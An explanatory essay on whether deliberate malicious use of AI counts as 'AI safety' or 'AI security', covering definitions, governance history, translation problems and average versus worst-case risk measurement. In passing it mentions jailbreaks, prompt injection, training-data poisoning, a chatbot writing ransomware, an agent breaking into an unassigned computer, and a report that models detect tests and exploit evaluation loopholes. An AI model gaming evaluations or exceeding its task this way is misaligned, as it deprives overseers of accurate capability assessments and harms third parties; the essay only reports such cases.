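# Should malicious use count as part of AI safety? What a broad definition does to risk governance

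## What do "safety" and "security" mean, and where does malicious use belong?

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of the technical work that popularised the term dealt with accidents, meaning harm that nobody involved intended, whether from a fault, a poor design or an unsuitable use. Many researchers and governments now also include malicious use (often just "misuse"), in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others, and attacks on AI systems, in which somebody tries to steal, corrupt, manipulate or disable the system. This broad definition covers all serious harm from AI. Other writers would limit AI safety to preventing unintended harm and leave deliberate harm to a neighbouring field, AI security.

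The disagreement over "safety" and "security" matters because the two words name institutes, funding programmes and subjects of negotiation between states. A reader who understands them differently from the writer may overlook much of the work they cover. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, doubts that progress will be swift and sustained until people share an understanding of what it means for the use of AI to be safe.

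Suppose a man with little programming skill asks an ordinary commercial chatbot for a program that will lock the files on someone else's computer and demand payment. The chatbot writes the program, and a week later a dental practice cannot open its patient records. The chatbot did what a malicious user asked, without malfunctioning or being hacked. Is this a failure of AI safety or of AI security?

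### Intent and direction

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) would place malicious use under security, because it distinguishes the two terms by intent. It defines an AI system as safe if the system does no unintended harm to people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system maintains confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) and availability (it works when people need it), even with an adversary present.

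They borrow an illustration from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch corruption, she attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that she computes from the message by a public method. Bob applies the same method to the message he receives, *m′*. If CRC(*m′*) differs from *S*, noise has changed something on the way. But an adversary, Eve, can alter the message and attach a new checksum computed from her version, so Bob detects no change. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that she shares with Bob and that Eve lacks. Noise and Eve could damage the message in exactly the same way, but the checksum protects only against noise.

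Engineers outside AI often use "safety" to mean the absence of unintended failures and "security" to mean the absence of malicious attacks. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues, 2021) uses these definitions in comparing fourteen formal methods for analysing the two properties together.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, first distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. In their account, safety typically means preventing harm that a system might inflict on the world around it, while security typically means protecting the system itself against harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders. Safety covers a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, a model that produces toxic text and a rogue AI beyond human control. Security covers the corruption of training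 data, the theft of private records from a model, and inputs crafted to make a model err. In the malware case, the dental practice was harmed and the chatbot was not, so by this distinction it is a safety problem.

Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, expresses the direction view as two questions: will the system harm its environment, and will threats in the environment harm the system? Zhao takes the formula from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the assurance of critical systems, and warns that it is not a complete definition. Engineering standards give it some support. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. This wording does not distinguish between intentional and accidental harm.

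Intent and the direction of harm are separate criteria, and a definition can use both. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) reviewed how people use "safety" and "security" in the power grid, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors. It proposed a framework to make the hidden differences explicit. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) summarises the framework as separating the words by origin and by consequence: safety deals with accidents that may damage the environment, and security with malicious attacks that may harm the system, the environment or both. Combining intent and direction gives four cases.

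| | The harm falls on the world | The harm falls on the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| No person intended it | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian. By intent: safety. By direction: safety. | A faulty script scrambles a model's training data. By intent: safety, loosely. By direction: neither word quite fits. |
| A person intended it | A user gets a chatbot to write malware. By intent: **security**. By direction: **safety**. | An intruder plants false examples in a model's training data. By intent: security. By direction: security. |

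The pedestrian and the intruder are easy to classify. The faulty script is harder. Lin and colleagues' definition of safety covers harm to people, environments and institutions, so the script counts only once the scrambled data causes such harm. Qi and colleagues' definition of security requires a malicious outsider, which this case lacks. Most engineers would call it a reliability problem. People disagree about the malware, since the same facts make it a security problem if classified by intent and a safety problem if classified by the direction of harm.

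Sorting risks by direction is therefore a middle position in the larger dispute. The broad definition of safety covers accidents, malicious use and attacks on AI systems, while separate definitions limit safety to accidents. Sorting by direction puts accidents and malicious use under safety, and attacks on AI systems under security.

### Where the lines blur

Both lines look less firm when applied literally. In a table of typical concerns, Lin and colleagues list the deliberate use of chatbots to generate malicious code under security. But their formal definition covers intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and the man who asked for the malware attacked none of these by typing a request. Their definition of safety might even cover his case, since it refers to "unintended" outcomes without specifying whose intention counts, and the chatbot's developers did not intend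 to shut down a dental practice. An intent-based definition has to count harm as deliberate if anyone involved meant it, and has to include the use of an uncompromised system to harm others under security.

The definition based on the direction of harm also leaves open what "the system" is, so two people can apply it correctly and reach different answers. For the chatbot's developer, the dental practice is part of the outside world, and the harm runs outward. For the person who looks after the practice's computers, those computers are the system and the malware came in from the environment, which makes the incident a textbook security breach.

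Suppose next that the chatbot refuses the plain request, and the man gets his program with a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. This involves an attack on the AI system as well as harm to the world. Qi and colleagues treat such cases as a causal chain in which an adversary causes a security failure and the resulting damage falls within the scope of safety. They class a chatbot's ability to reject unlawful requests as a safety problem, and the jailbreak that defeats the refusal as a security problem, because it breaches the system's integrity. They argue that, from a security perspective, a broken safeguard is a failure even when the chatbot's answer is too naive to help anyone do damage. Oddly, this means that the same man with the same purpose becomes a security problem in their sense only if the developer has installed a safeguard for him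 to break.

Intent is also hard to see from outside. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which people feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and they point to the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. They separate the fields by threat model as well as by direction. A threat model states who or what might cause harm, with what abilities and by what route. Security work usually assumes an adversary and safety work usually does not, though they note that safety work increasingly considers adversaries too. Zhao emphasizes direction but still lists misuse among the risks that security has to handle.

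Even "misuse" is ambiguous. Lin and colleagues apply it both to an attacker who tricks a model into writing disinformation and to a user who innocently relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice. In the safety engineering that Zhao describes, engineers routinely consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which doesn't require an attacker. For example, a person who stands on the top rung of a ladder is misusing it. "Malicious use" is the clearer term for the malware case.

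Harm caused by an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction, can also be hard to place in the table. An agent may break into a computer that nobody told it to attack. The result looks like an attack, but no person intended the harm.

### Three meanings of "security"

Sending malicious use to "security" does not settle much, because people who talk about AI use that word for at least three things.

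In computer science, "AI security" usually means protecting AI systems. *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course on trust and safety, defines it as protecting AI systems from adversarial attack and exploitation. Its examples are jailbreaks, data poisoning, model theft, and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material that a model reads. Because this definition covers attacks on the AI system itself, it includes the man with the malware only if he used a jailbreak.

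"Security" can also mean protecting everyone else from attackers who use AI. Here the AI system is the weapon, and the target may be a dental practice, a bank or a voter. Most methods for protecting a model from theft don't help these victims. They want the model's owner to refuse the attacker's request, or their own computers to withstand the attack.

Security can also mean national security, the protection of a state and its population. Whether a harm falls under this meaning depends on how much is at stake for the country, not on whether anyone intended it or whether AI was the target or the means. A foreign intelligence service that steals a powerful model attacks an AI system, and the theft is a matter of national security. A swindler who has a chatbot write letters to pensioners uses AI to attack others, but his fraud is not a national security matter. A faulty AI controller that blacks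 out half a country is a national security problem with no attacker. Zhao notes that when the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it explained the word "security" by referring to national security and criminal misuse.

So two officials can agree that malicious use "belongs to security" but have different work in mind. One might hire people to guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, while the other might hire people to test whether the model helps novices write ransomware.

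### How "AI safety" widened

Lin and colleagues trace the phrase "AI safety" to worries that became prominent from the mid-2000s about a hypothetical machine with general or superhuman intelligence. The fear was that such a system would be misaligned, meaning it would pursue ends that its developers and users did not intend. "Safety" meant protecting humanity from the machine, and those discussions rarely covered human attackers.

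In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which brought the subject closer to the machine learning of the day. The paper focused on accidents. It covered how to keep a system from causing unintended side effects, how to let it explore without doing damage, and how to supervise it when people don't have time to check all its work. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged security as a closely related field but left it to others, as both Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues point out.

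*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, sorted the threats into digital, physical and political security. The best-known early treatment of malicious use therefore classed it as "security", the word that supporters of separate definitions would choose today. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added a third category, structure, to accidents and misuse. They argued that the two existing categories leave out the ways AI changes the conditions under which people and states act. How well the division into accidents and misuse holds is still disputed.

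By 2021, some machine-learning researchers had begun to treat security problems as part of safety. According to Qi and colleagues, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, did this with many such problems. Lin and colleagues give the example of adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to mislead it. Qi and colleagues also found writers in the security community who treat AI safety as part of AI security.

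Public bodies took different approaches to safety and security. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning-enabled systems that expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against such adversaries through its own programme. The US standards institute NIST listed safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI risk framework. When the US government set up an AI safety institute within NIST, members of a panel convened by the National AI Advisory Committee argued over the institute's scope. Qi and colleagues report that some worried about expanding the definition of safety, while others replied that safety objectives could not be met without doing so.

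The broader usage prevailed internationally. The UK called its November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, and the declaration that 28 countries endorsed there listed intentional misuse alongside unintended problems of control. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts published in January 2025 with support from the UK government, defines safety to include keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", as quoted by Lin and colleagues. They also quote its much narrower definition of security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. These definitions come close to separating safety from security by the direction of harm, since they treat malware written by a model as a safety matter and theft of the model as a security matter.

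Lin and colleagues suggest that "AI safety" became a prominent and broad term in international discussion because the worst outcomes, up to human extinction, are so grave. They grant that a catch-all term is useful for the general public and for high-level policy, but object to it in technical work, where they think it hides which tools a problem needs. Developers' habits probably played a part too, since a company whose safety team handles harmful requests will naturally call the whole job safety. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never in a discussion of AI security as such.

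In 2026, Stamos teaches the broad definition as standard. On this definition, AI safety covers all efforts to prevent AI from causing harm, whether through misalignment, intentional misuse, accidents or effects on society. He adds that different communities use the phrase differently. One of his slides compares ten risk frameworks. By his reckoning, all ten cover malicious use, but four leave out everyday operational accidents, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. Those four are the frameworks of the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an academic overview by Hendrycks and colleagues. A tick on a slide is a coarse judgement, and these four concentrate on catastrophic harm, which explains much of the gap. Still, this is nearly the reverse of 2016, when AI safety focused on accidents and left malicious use to other fields.

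### Languages with one word

All of this depends on English having two words. Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. Spiekermann adds German (*Sicherheit*), Spanish (*seguridad*), Portuguese (*segurança*) and Swedish (*säkerhet*), and holds that most languages make no distinction. Speakers of these languages can still express the difference when they need to. French engineers add a qualifier to *sécurité*. According to *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010), they use *sécurité innocuité* for safety and *sécurité confidentialité* for security, even though confidentiality is only one part of security.

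Zhao, who writes mainly for Chinese engineers, complains that they have to work out the difference between safety and security from context every time, not that they fail to see it. Forms, checklists and databases, he says, supply no context. He gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have a remedy for every dangerous situation they have identified. An attacker could get past the check on the car's software updates and install one that changes how the car perceives the road. This security threat defeats the safety claim. If the review documents call both *anquan* problems, Zhao argues, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of dangerous situations is complete, and never ask for a threat model or for evidence that the update check works. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word familiar from the protection of embassies and their staff, for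 security. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and he concedes that only years of use can show whether people will adopt the new usage.

Qi and colleagues expect the trouble to be worse in negotiations, and they draw an analogy with nuclear weapons. When American officials considered sharing nuclear know-how with other countries, they often found it feasible to share safety techniques, which prevent accidents. Security techniques were harder to share, because explaining how a weapon is guarded may reveal weaknesses in its protection. Both sides therefore had to know exactly which kind was on offer, but in Chinese or Russian the noun alone does not distinguish safety from security. For AI, Qi and colleagues imagine the United States seeking an agreement on "AI safety" in the broad sense, which includes security. Its partners, used to treaties that treat the two subjects separately,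 might be surprised to find that the negotiations covered security.

The opposite error could happen just as easily. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so translating "AI safety" as *anquan* preserves the broad definition fairly well but loses the narrow one. A government that offered to share its AI safety methods, meaning methods for preventing accidents, might seem to be offering the security protections around its models as well. Qi and colleagues draw their scenario from the nuclear case and present it as a possibility, so it is more a reasoned warning than a finding. They recommend that the parties write down which objectives the word covers before talks begin, a precaution that takes little effort in any language.

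## What is gained by counting malicious use as a safety problem?

Negotiators who define "safety" have to decide whether to include malicious use. The fullest argument for a broad definition is in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), although malicious use is not the paper's main subject. The two philosophers propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, makes no exception for intentional harm.

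### One field for all harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering. They ask what purposes a concept should serve and then look for the version that serves them best, even if people currently use the word differently. They think the choice of definition matters because a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, what funders pay for and which experts politicians consult.

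They set two tests for a concept of AI safety. It should explain what unites the research that people already regard as central to the field, and it should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They then compare the Safety Conception with two narrower ones that they find in how researchers talk and organise themselves. The Catastrophic Conception confines the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and manages the risk. It includes only work that uses the methods of that discipline.

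On the first test, they argue that both narrower conceptions leave out research that plainly belongs. Most technical AI safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection with catastrophe. Methods for looking inside a model, for example, are useful whether the harm is large or small. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, since engineering methods can't settle that. All these projects share the aim of reducing harm. A still wider definition would bring in work with other aims, such as research on when using AI to govern people is legitimate, and the field would lose its unity.

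For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. In the first, funders and politicians favour projects and experts solely according to how much they can help reduce harm. In the other two, some useful projects automatically lose priority because they deal with present harms or don't look like engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would probably prevent more harm. To readers who fear that this community would neglect catastrophes, they reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm.

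This is mainly an argument for counting social harms such as bias, invasion of privacy and economic damage as safety problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on those subjects to publish in the same places as researchers on catastrophic risk, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They assume, without arguing for it, that malicious use is a safety problem. Their examples of catastrophic harm include large-scale terrorism and cybersecurity breaches, and they describe red-teaming, in which testers pose as malicious users, as ordinary safety research.

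The first part of their argument carries over to malicious use fairly well. They point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is the text they were trained on. By the same reasoning, a developer who removes bomb recipes from the training text protects against both a terrorist and a bored teenager who might injure himself, without needing to know who will ask or why.

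The argument about reducing harm applies less well to malicious use. It assumes that work excluded from AI safety will lose money and influence, but supporters of separate definitions would assign malicious use to AI security, a field with its own experts and funders. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that research on algorithmic bias also has its own field and is still often missing from political discussions of AI safety. That is a reasonable worry about bias, but governments listen more readily to specialists in terrorism and cyberattacks.

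The comparison of three imagined communities is also too easy, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first one judges every project on its merits. A broad definition removes one obstacle to good priorities, but a real field that adopted one might still follow fashion or the interests of its largest donors.

Their evidence of existing usage is also mixed. They quote four descriptions of the field to show that many researchers already accept something like the Safety Conception. Two of these, from Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, refer to *unintended* behaviour, which is much closer to the narrow definition. Only one, the Wikipedia entry, mentions misuse by name.

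Lin and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that accidents and deliberate attacks call for different "toolboxes". People with the same aim may need different methods. Doctors and firefighters both try to keep people alive, but that is no reason to train them together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that a field can contain several methods, as medicine does, and that their definition doesn't require a single one.

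### Gaps between owners

A second argument for the broad definition is that harm often has more than one cause. Suppose a carmaker has a safety team, which measures how often its self-driving cars misread road signs in rain and fog, and a security team, which guards the company's computers. Someone plants doctored pictures on a public website from which the company collects training images, and the cars learn to ignore any stop sign with a certain sticker. Both teams do their jobs, but neither finds the problem, because no sign on the safety team's test route has the sticker and nobody broke into a computer. Then a car drives through a junction where the stop sign has the sticker and hits a cyclist.

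Qi and colleagues argue that security is often a precondition of safety. They also describe how an organisation can become preoccupied with either attackers or accidents. If it thinks mainly about determined attackers, it may reject a simple precaution because an expert could get round it, even though the precaution would have prevented many ordinary failures. An organisation preoccupied with accidents may overlook how an adversary could use the system to do harm on a large scale. Treating both kinds of harm as safety problems would at least oblige somebody to consider both.

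But a broad definition of AI safety can also leave a gap in regulation if policymakers don't share it. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" regulation and assume that everyone knows it includes security. The policymakers who take up the proposal come from fields that separate safety from security, so they write rules about accidents and leave out attackers. Qi and colleagues recommend that risk management explicitly name both objectives, whichever definitions people prefer. They note that American regulators eventually had to do so for medical devices.

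Some companies try to cover all the risks while keeping "safety" and "security" as separate terms. Cisco (2025), which sells networking and security products, calls AI security and AI safety complementary dimensions of a "unified risk framework". Its definition of security covers protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, loss of availability and tampering, while its definition of safety concerns whether they behave ethically, reliably, fairly and in line with human values. The case of the man who got a chatbot to write malware fits either definition. A chatbot that helps him is not behaving ethically, and his request may also count as unauthorised use if the developer's terms forbid it. Separate safety and security teams could therefore both handle his case, or neither could handle it because each assumes the other has.

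A single definition would not remove that problem. A carmaker with one large safety department would still assign the fog tests and the protection of its training data to different people, because the work requires different skills. To protect the cyclist, the company needed someone whose job included asking how tampering with pictures might affect how the car drives. A broad definition makes it easier to argue for such a post, and a manager with authority over both teams is more likely to create it, but a company with separate safety and security departments can create it too. The coverage argument is therefore a stronger case for sharing responsibility between teams than for calling both kinds of work "safety".

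### One summit, one report

The broad definition has worked best in diplomacy. Governments can send a minister to one summit and nominate one expert to one panel, whereas separate meetings on accidents, crime and weapons would each need staff and attention. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, listed its results in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023). He credited the summit with establishing the safety institutes and appointing Yoshua Bengio to lead a shared scientific report. Although the summit was named for safety, he thought its most important achievement was probably consensus on the technology's *security* risks, alongside other risks to society.

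The *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific report that grew out of Bletchley, is the best-known report on AI safety and the strongest evidence for the coordination argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel had nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Some of the staff who support the writers of this safety report come from the UK's AI Security Institute, and the rest come from Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

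Readers who worry about different harms can use the same findings. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities may therefore go unnoticed before release. This matters both to an official who fears that criminals will use a model for cyberattacks and to one who fears that people will lose control of it. If separate expert panels had studied the two risks, one of these officials might have learned of the problem later or not at all.

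Governments can use a broad definition of AI safety and still treat different harms differently. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which places misuse and crime beside unreliable information, failures of critical systems, slow changes to society, and catastrophe. It recommends different responses according to how fast a harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it. Frequent, fast harms call for prompt containment, and those that build up slowly call for long-term monitoring. Where the damage might be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous abilities before release, set limits in advance and keep the means to shut the system down. Because intent plays no part in this sorting, a wave of AI-written fraud and a faulty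 update that corrupts thousands of bank accounts would both call for prompt containment.

None of this proves that the word "safety" was necessary. A summit on "AI safety and security" might have attracted the same ministers, and there is no comparable summit to test this against. In the University of Oxford collection, John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, suggested that "safety" may have been an attempt to find a notion neutral enough for different factions to gather under. If so, people could agree on the word partly because it committed them to little. Tasioulas thought that the declaration's importance might be largely symbolic, and that its values still had to be turned into regulation. Trager, who was much more enthusiastic, acknowledged that the summit had not established an agreed path to international standards and oversight.

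Three years later, the World Internet Conference used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess how well 24 countries had prepared to govern the most capable AI systems. Most were relatively strong on institutions and organisation, but weaker on technical evaluation, checking whether developers comply and holding them to account. On some indicators, including control over how developers deploy their systems and incident reporting, fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements. Broad agreement on safety has so far done more to help governments set up institutions and hold meetings than to get the checks carried out.

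Ciaran Martin, another Oxford contributor, said that disinformation, bias in public services, advanced cyberattacks and easier access to biochemical weapons all need both different solutions and a global community working together. One can agree on the need for global cooperation and still want separate definitions for the people who design the solutions.

### Dilution

If "safety" includes every bad thing that AI might do, the word may no longer help anyone decide what to work on. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) analyses this problem as "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. A concept creeps horizontally when it extends to new kinds of thing, and vertically when it extends to milder cases. "Bullying", for example, once referred to deliberate, repeated aggression by children against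 weaker children. It crept horizontally when people applied it to adults in offices, and vertically when they applied it to single or unintentional acts.

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has crept beyond its meaning in safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. AI safety has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as discriminatory hiring software, and existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse. It has also crept vertically to include milder effects on mental wellbeing, such as distress after long conversations with a chatbot.

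Fearnley and Habli decline to judge whether broadening the definition of safety is good overall, but they identify two benefits. The first is more holistic risk management, because people who consider many harms together are more likely to see how the harms interact and what trade-offs they are making. The second concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. When "safety" can mean many things, the developer has to state which harms the argument covers, why they matter, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

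That second benefit is a little paradoxical, because the vagueness of the word becomes a reason for people to be precise. It works only if a regulator or customer insists on precision. When one does, it helps with malicious use, since a developer who has to list the harms can't quietly assume that every user is honest. Fearnley and Habli say little about this, though they mention earlier, limited attempts to address safety and security risks together in one safety case.

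One cost they list is disputes within the field over its scope and priorities. As an example, they quote Tasioulas, who complained that the Bletchley declaration had stretched safety to cover human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". Another cost is the danger that a term covering everything becomes useless in practice. They also mention "safetywashing", in which general improvements to a model are counted as progress on safety.

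The journalist Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, objected to using one term for nearly every drawback of automation. He compared it to asking the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, to also handle discrimination, retraining for people who lose their jobs, and carbon emissions. He argued that no organisation could do all of that properly. He also feared that political disputes about one subject would damage work on the others. One participant in an advisory panel told him that the broad definition mixed content moderation, which is inherently political, with uncontroversial efforts to prevent bioweapons. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told him that different problems usually deserve different thinking, and that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' software lend fairly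 should have different names.

Malicious use is missing from these complaints. Fearnley and Habli's examples of creep are injustice, existential risk and wellbeing. Their closest example to malicious use is AI-generated propaganda, which they class as a systemic injustice because of its effect on democracy. A poisoning that a murderer plans with a chatbot's help is harm to human health, so by their own starting point it would hardly count as creep. Albergotti objects to adding the ethnic diversity of generated images to AI safety. He groups the people who prevent an accidental nuclear war with those who stop criminals from making bioweapons, and wants image diversity handled elsewhere. His proposed boundary separates grave physical danger, whether from accidents or malicious use, from social policy.

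Narrower definitions of AI safety have also included malicious use. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute made the opposite criticism to Tasioulas, saying that the Bletchley summit had defined safety too narrowly, around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. That definition still had room for malicious use. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), a narrower approach might leave out ethical concerns such as bias. When Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but kept malicious use.

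So the dilution objection, as its best-known supporters make it, is an argument against some versions of the broad definition but not against including malicious use. Part of it does apply to malicious use, because that category includes disinformation as well as bioweapons, and action against disinformation soon becomes content moderation, with the political trouble that Albergotti's source described.

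Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes that AI safety began as a narrow concept that was later diluted. She told Albergotti that foundational work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition, and that the UK's institute was trying to narrow it. Her account fits the trust and safety teams she mentions, which have long dealt with abuse of online services, but it fits less well with the technical papers of the 2010s that covered only accidents.

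Malicious use might crowd out accidents, a different kind of dilution that deserves more attention than it gets. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* spends about 26 pages on malicious use, roughly twice as many as on malfunctions. Stamos's comparison of risk frameworks, described earlier, supports the same concern. Page counts are weak evidence, since fraud, cyberattacks and weapons may simply need more explanation than unreliable answers. But a safety engineer who worries that the word "safety" is losing its meaning has better reason to worry about accidents being crowded out than about malicious use being included.

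### Does a broad word bring broad attention?

Supporters of the broad definition assume that people who call something a safety problem will then work on it. Qi and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They found that "safety" appeared far more often than "security" in Meta's Llama 2 report, and saw the same imbalance in reports of that period from OpenAI and Google. They also found that developers seldom discussed systematically how their models would withstand attacks. Meta's constant attention to safety did not lead it to ask the questions that a security specialist would have asked.

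The count can't show that the broad term caused the omission, since a company might neglect attacks whatever term it used. It is also better evidence about attacks on AI systems than about malicious use, because a developer can write at length about refusing requests for bomb recipes without needing the word "security".

Companies have already taken precautions against malicious use while treating it as a safety problem. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which explain how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Several companies added safeguards against malicious use to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

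## Can accidents and attacks be measured in the same way?

When a company measures how well a model's safeguards work, the answer depends on whether it is worried about accidents or attackers. This is the main technical argument for separate definitions. Lin and colleagues' claim about different toolboxes is also easiest to check by looking at measurement.

### Averages and maximums

To estimate accidents, a tester takes a fair sample of the requests that a system ordinarily receives and counts the failures. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of ordinary requests that take the form *x*, and let *L*(*x*) be the loss, meaning the harm that follows when the system answers *x*. The average-case measure multiplies each loss by how often its request comes up, and adds the results:

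average loss = Σ *p*(*x*) × *L*(*x*), summed over ordinary requests

An attacker doesn't send requests at random. He looks for the one that does the most harm, however rare it is in ordinary use, so the worst-case measure leaves *p*(*x*) out:

worst loss = max *L*(*x*), taken over every request that an attacker could send

Suppose a chatbot reveals its customers' passwords only when a message contains a particular string of forty random characters. Its average loss is practically zero because no honest customer will ever type the string, but its worst possible loss is every password it holds.

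Qi and colleagues point out that the usual ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests aim for good average performance. The developer collects a large set of forbidden requests that testers have thought of and trains the model until it rarely answers them. Defence against an adversary is a minimax problem, in which the developer chooses the defences that make the worst loss as small as possible, assuming the attacker will then pick the most harmful request still open to him. A failure that would happen by chance once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions.

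People also judge the results for accidents and attacks differently. A filter that stops 99% of accidental failures is good, but security researchers tend to consider a defence broken once somebody finds one attack that reliably gets past it. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating safeguards separately with and without an adversary. They cite work on image recognition in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still helped the software handle ordinary distortions.

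### Two chatbots

Suppose a bank is choosing between two customer-service chatbots, and counts a failure whenever one of them shows a customer's details to somebody else. System A fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests but resists attack. System B fails on 1 in a million ordinary requests, but one attack always works on it. The bank receives 10 million requests a day.

| Attacks per day | Share of all requests | A's failures | B's failures |
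|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 10,010 |

With honest customers, B is a hundred times better. If *q* is the share of requests that are attacks, B becomes worse when *q* + (1 − *q*)/1,000,000 is greater than (1 − *q*)/10,000. This happens once *q* exceeds a threshold just under 1 in 10,000, or about 990 attacks a day.

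The bank can learn the ordinary failure rates from its records, but it can't learn *q* that way. Last month's figure depends on how many people knew of the attack then and chose to use it. If somebody posts the attack on a forum, one person with a simple script could send 990 attacks in a morning. The attackers choose *q*, and they are more likely to choose a high one if the bank buys B.

The example presents A too favorably, because no test could establish that it resists every attack. If B fails 10 times in 10 million ordinary requests, the bank can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is near 1 in a million, as long as customers keep making similar requests. But if fifty testers attack A for a month without success, the bank knows only that those fifty failed, and another attacker might succeed in an afternoon. The table also treats every failure as equally bad, although an attacker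 would probably target the richest accounts.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Risk analysts outside AI have argued for years about whether one formula can cover both accidents and attacks. The best-known candidate is Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability that a harmful event or attack occurs, vulnerability is the probability that it gets through the defences, and consequence is the damage if it does.

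The formula works well for floods. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces its use back to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. Engineers use past records to estimate how often the river will reach a given level, the soil and the levee's design to estimate how likely the levee is to fail, and maps and property records to estimate what the water would destroy. They can multiply the three estimates because building a levee doesn't make the river rise less often. The terms can still affect one another, since a levee encourages people to build houses behind it, which raises the damage when it fails, but analysts can study that effect and allow for it.

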